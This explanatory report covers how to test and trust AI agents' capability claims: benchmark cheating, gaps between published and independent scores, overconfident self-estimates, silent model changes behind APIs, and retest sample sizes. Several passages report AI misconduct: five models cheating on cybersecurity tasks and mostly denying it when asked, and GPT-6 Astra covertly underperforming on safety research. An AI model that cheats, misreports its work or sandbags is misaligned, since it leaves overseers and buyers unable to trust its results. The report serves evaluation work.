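The second agent might have solved some of the tasks where it took a shortcut honestly if it had not found one, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. To narrow this range, the tester has to close the loophole and run the tasks again. Testers also can't simply subtract Gray Swan's rates from scores on other benchmarks, because opportunities to cheat differ from test to test.

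Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore need to inspect the record of each run and the state the agent left the system in.

### Is accurate prediction enough?

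If a score reliably predicts how many claims an agent will file correctly, a buyer could reasonably ignore the name of the capability and whether the score measures planning, reading or both. The buyer can check the prediction against results, whereas an argument about what planning is may never end. Routers already choose models from patterns in past results, without naming any abilities.

The weakness of this view is that a prediction can fail when the conditions behind it change. In case 2 of the invented correlations, the planning score predicts performance on the firm's jobs because agents that plan well also tend to read well. A developer could train a new model on thousands of planning puzzles, raising its planning score without improving its ability to read screenshots. If the jobs mostly require reading, a prediction based on the old correlation will overestimate how well the new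 agent does them. Contamination and cheating also make predictions fail, because they raise the score without improving what the buyer cares about.

Regulators depend even more on the name being accurate. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model can count as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The relevant harms may never have happened, so there may be no past cases to check a prediction against. A regulator then has to infer what harm the model might cause from what it can do, which requires a score that reflects the named capability.

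Kearns acknowledges that his analysis can't establish causes, because it uses only existing results. He suggests intervening on the parts of a model's network that are linked to a capability. A tester without access to the network can intervene on the task instead. For the office agent, the tester could keep the receipts and the accounts program the same but vary the number of steps the agent has to put in order. If the success rate falls as the number of steps grows, and recovers when the tester supplies a written plan, poor planning is a likely cause of the failures. If the plan makes no difference, the agent may be losing track of its progress or clicking the wrong button, and a developer relying on a low "planning" score would try to fix the wrong thing.

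## How reported capability comes apart from measured capability

A score can reflect the right capability and still mislead a buyer who reads it months later. Suppose the office agent's provider states on the agent card that it files 70% of claims correctly, but a firm that tests the agent measures 60%. The provider's figure may have been wrong from the start, or the agent may have changed since. The firm may also use the agent under different conditions, or its test may not have shown everything the agent can do. If the difference grows over time, it is called capability drift.

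The firm can estimate how much each cause contributes by changing one thing at a time. These results are invented:

| Source of the figure | Success | Drop | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card | 70% | | |
| Original version, original conditions | 68% | 2 points | Wrong claim |
| Current version, original conditions | 65% | 3 points | Changed agent |
| Current version, the firm's conditions | 60% | 5 points | Different conditions |

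This requires access to the old version, a record of the original conditions and many tasks. With 100 tasks per test, the 95% range for a difference is about 13 points either way. Ability that the agent doesn't show could lower any of the three measured figures, so the firm has to look for it separately.

### Claims that were wrong when made

Simple reporting errors seem rare on the SWE-bench leaderboard. Bulut recomputed the success rates of the 41 runs that had a stated rate, and 39 matched within one percentage point. The other two had broken result files. One marked every task as failed despite a stated rate of 69.6%, and the other marked 89.8% of tasks as failed despite a stated rate of 52.8%. Another 127 runs had no stated rate to check. Recomputing a rate only checks the arithmetic, so it can't reveal memorised answers or a provider who submitted the best of several runs.

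Independent reruns are a stronger check. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own results for eight models from different developers. The published scores were 0.7 points higher on average, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. But each comparison could only detect an exaggeration of at least about 4 to 6 points. *How We Built This* describes a project that matched developers' scores with independent ones in March 2026 and found that the developers' scores were typically 0.2 points higher. The matches cover only 15 benchmarks, and they can't show whether developers trained on the questions.

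Broader claims have held up less well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and reproduced the company's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on CAISI's non-public test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

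DeepSeek V4 showed a similar gap between reported and measured capability. In its developer's figures, it matched models released about two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests, some of which were non-public, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Even if every published score is accurate, the scores together can make a model look more capable than it is, because developers choose which benchmarks to report and the training data may include public test questions.

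Developers' reports seldom include third-party evaluations. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that only eight included one, while 22 copied at least some of the scores of competing models from other reports. The source of a copied score can change which model appears better. *Rufus-Air* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29 on a conversation benchmark in a report by NVIDIA but 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. A new model that scored 50 would rank below GPT-OSS-120B using the first figure and above it using the second.

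### Agents' estimates of their own success

Delegating software could also ask an agent how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software repair tasks. After an agent finished a repair, a second agent built on the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC |
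|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were too high and barely better than guessing (0.5) at separating good repairs from bad ones. Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overestimate by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this merely lowered all estimates by about the same amount, and a statistical correction worked better.

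Newer models still overestimate their performance. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models could test their work on example cases but were scored on hidden ones. All 14 overestimated their scores on the hidden cases, by 21 points on average. Where Cole and colleagues could score both kinds of case, the models scored 18 points higher on the examples than on the hidden cases, but had predicted a gap of only 5.5 points.

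The same forecasts were more useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight achieved 41% of the possible gain from a perfect choice. An agent's estimate may therefore help the agent decide which draft to submit, even though a buyer shouldn't read the estimate as a success rate. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents overestimated their scores less when they knew more about the task.

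Agents sometimes underestimate their own performance. In *AgentTime* (2026), 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of its own running time were too long, with a median forecast of 15 minutes against a median actual running time of 6. Self-descriptions of propensities are unreliable too. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' questionnaire answers about traits such as caution with people's ratings of their behaviour, and found an average correlation of only 0.09.

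### Changes behind an unchanged name

Most agents reach their model through an API, an interface to someone else's servers, so the model can change without the agent's provider noticing. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 such APIs for more than four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and requested a single token, the unit of text a model produces. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens and compared their averages over 24 requests with those over the next 24.

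Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none at the 19 OpenAI services. Two of the companies the researchers contacted replied that they couldn't share details. The method doesn't show what changed or whether the model got worse, and one of the changes was probably superficial. It also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses how to detect changes with few tokens at services that return only text.

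A company may also serve a different model from the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists compressed versions, fine-tuned variants and models from other families as possible substitutes. Partial substitution is harder to notice. If the advertised model succeeds 70% of the time and a company sends 10% of requests to a model that succeeds 40% of the time, overall success falls only to 67%. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for responses that would be unusual for the advertised model. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 services that made no substitutions.

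The scaffold can change as well. Chauvin and colleagues note that the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt (its standing instructions) in three incidents in 2025. The software that connects an agent to its model can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer service benchmark between its own interface and a standard one. If the office agent's provider replaces the tool that reads screenshots, the agent's old success rate may no longer apply, even with the same model.

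Names and version numbers often don't capture differences that affect an agent's ability. Bulut predicted leaderboard runs from earlier runs with the same model and scaffold names. The 95% ranges for these predictions contained the true ability only 58% of the time, so something other than measurement error must have differed between the runs.

### Different conditions of use

The same agent can perform differently for a customer depending on how its model is served. Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason, but the setting may not reach the model. Epoch AI found that one company's service for GPT-OSS never received the setting from the gateway, so all three effort levels performed the same. Other services allowed too few tokens for the model to finish its answers.

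Time limits affect scores even when an agent never reaches them. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with the longer limit, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Time limits can also reverse the ranking of two agents. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when both had an eighth of the full time or less, but trailed it by 10 points when both had the full time.

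The effect of tool access is less consistent. Web search made no measurable difference to five models' average results on these engineering tasks, but an office agent can't file anything if it can't log in to the accounts program. Prompts can affect scores even on written questions. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI didn't use Z.ai's recommended prompt.

Measured capability also depends on the choice of tasks. Cole and colleagues found a gap between example cases and hidden cases of 10.6 points when both came from the same source, and 23.8 points when they differed by design. A provider who tests the office agent only on its own sample receipts could therefore report a figure that is accurate for those receipts but that no customer will get in practice.

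### Ability that a test fails to bring out

A low score is sometimes caused by a technical fault. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with official records. On one benchmark, the Pythia model's answers in the official records were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers that scored low but above zero.

Refusals can also hide what a model can do. To measure the full capabilities of leading US models, CAISI used versions without some of the safeguards in the public versions. Models can underperform without refusing. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

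A tester can repeat the task with more time, a different prompt or a different stated purpose, and inspect the record of each run. Reliable success in any of these versions shows that the agent has the ability, but an agent that fails in all of them may still have it. A buyer needs to know how the agent will perform in ordinary use, while a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities needs to know what it could do at its best.

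### Versions, evidence and expiry dates

A provider can make a capability claim easier to check and keep current in five steps:

1. Identify the whole agent. The version identifier should change whenever the model, prompt, tools, scaffold code or settings change. A digest computed from a list of all these parts does this automatically, but it can't detect a silent change to a model on another company's servers.
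2. Attach the evidence. This includes the tasks or a description of them, the result for each task, the number of attempts, the limits and the test date.
3. Set an expiry date for the result.
4. Monitor the agent cheaply between tests.
5. Retest on a schedule, and also after any new version or suspected change.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that 98% lacked at least one detail from its minimum list for reproducing a result. Results for individual tasks are particularly useful. Bulut used them to find the broken files, and they also showed that Pythia had given empty answers, which a low total score would have hidden.

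*Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) includes expiry times in signed descriptions of agents. The agent publishes a description with a creation time and a lifetime, and has to refresh it before it expires. It can also revoke the description early. A client rejects a description if it has expired, its signature is invalid or the digest of its formal schema doesn't match the stated version.

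In a simulation where agents changed often, a two-part job succeeded about 82% of the time when agents' descriptions expired after 5 seconds, but only about 52% when they expired after 60 seconds. When agents didn't change, the success rate stayed near 86%. Short lifetimes suit facts like battery charge and permissions, which can change at any moment. They don't keep a reported success rate current, because an agent can refresh its description without taking a new test. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* likewise attaches its expiry time to an agent's registration.

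Each test result needs its own expiry date, perhaps weeks or months after the test. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. If changes happened at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be about 7% within a month and 35% within six months. Rates differed widely between companies, so using the same expiry period for every agent would be too long for some and unnecessarily short for others.

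Cheap monitoring helps determine when to retest an agent. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks with their method cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for hourly runs of a 100-question mathematics test. When a check detects a change, a full retest can show whether the change matters for expense claims.

### The number of tasks in a retest

Suppose the office agent's old version really succeeds on 70% of claims and the new one on 60%. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of tasks for each version is approximately

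n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.6, it gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or 353. A slightly more exact version gives about 355.

| Fall in success | Independent tasks per version |
|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | About 355 |
| 70% to 65% | About 1,375 |
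| 70% to 67% | About 3,760 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. The last row matches the earlier example of partial substitution, and the number of tasks it requires is why a success rate is a poor way to detect such substitution. The tasks also have to be independent, so running 36 claims ten times each doesn't count as 360 tasks.

Giving both versions the same claims can save a lot of work. If 15% of the claims are filed correctly only by the old version and 5% only by the new one, about 155 shared claims are enough. The firm then has to keep those claims secret, or the provider could train the new version on them.

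At Ge and colleagues' figure of $350 to $500 for 500 software tasks, 355 similar tasks would cost $250 to $355, and monthly retests would cost about $3,000 to $4,300 a year. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level also have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the firm should repeat any test with a worrying result before it replaces the agent.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test needs fewer tasks because it skips those that are far too easy or too hard. It requires a collection of tasks with known difficulties and works as follows:

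1. Start with an estimate of the agent's ability, such as the average for similar agents.
2. Choose the unused task whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
3. Run the task, then raise the estimate after a success or lower it after a failure.
4. Repeat until the test reaches a set length or the estimate is precise enough.

Under the basic item response model, a task provides information about an agent's ability in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 when the agent has a 50% chance and 0.09 when it has a 90% chance, so the easier task provides just over a third as much information.

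Bulut compared adaptive tests with random selections from the 500 SWE-bench tasks. The table shows how closely the resulting ability estimates correlated with those from the full benchmark.

| Number of tasks | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A correlation of 0.98 means that 25 tasks put the agents in nearly the right order. Ordering them is easier than detecting a small change in one agent, because their success rates ranged from 0.4% to 79.2%. Correlation also would not show a fall in ability that affected every agent equally.

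With 25 adaptive tasks, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 3.2 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points if the errors are normally distributed. The difference between two such tests then has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so a firm would detect a fall from 70% to 60% between versions only about 42% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 63 tasks per version, if errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks.

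That is far fewer than 355, but it assumes the old difficulties still apply to the new version. An update might break only the claims in two currencies, and an adaptive test could miss this if it happened to choose none of them. A firm that cares about a particular kind of claim should include a fixed number of those claims in every retest.

### Who benefits from overclaiming, and who pays for tests

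Providers can profit from exaggerating their agents' abilities when work is assigned based on their descriptions. Suppose two office agents each succeed on 60% of claims, but one provider advertises 90%. Software that selects agents by advertised success rate will send all its work to that provider. If the provider earns money for every attempt, the failures cost it nothing until customers leave.

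Trial tasks reduce the advantage agents gain from misleading descriptions of themselves. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, a fifth of the agents published such descriptions. About 2% of jobs succeeded when clients took the top search result, and about 66% succeeded when clients first gave candidates a small trial task and required signed records for the final step. The simulation didn't use real agents, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

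Payment by results also makes exaggeration less attractive. If success earns $1 and failure costs $1, an agent with a 40% chance of success loses an average of $0.20 per job and should decline. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models nine coding jobs in a row on these terms, and the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Penalties may therefore deter a dishonest provider without correcting an agent that sincerely overestimates its abilities.

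Somebody still has to pay for independent tests. Providers have the money but also an interest in the result. A buyer wants accurate results, but if it publishes them, its competitors benefit for free. Directories could charge providers a listing fee and choose the testers themselves, although a directory that depends on fees may hesitate to remove its largest customers. Public bodies such as CAISI don't have that conflict of interest, but they are unlikely to test every expense agent.

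*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes non-profit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors. No single funder would be indispensable, and companies would have no seats on the auditors' boards. Auditors would publish results when a model is released and could report two scores, one using the company's preferred scaffold and the other using a standard scaffold. This would help with new models, but buyers of agents would also need tests after each update.

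Testers should use an ordinary customer account where possible, because a provider that recognises a test could serve a better model for it. Chauvin and colleagues warn that companies could similarly learn to recognise monitoring requests and answer them consistently while changing everything else. Even with an ordinary account, testers need new claims for each round, because the provider will have seen the old ones.
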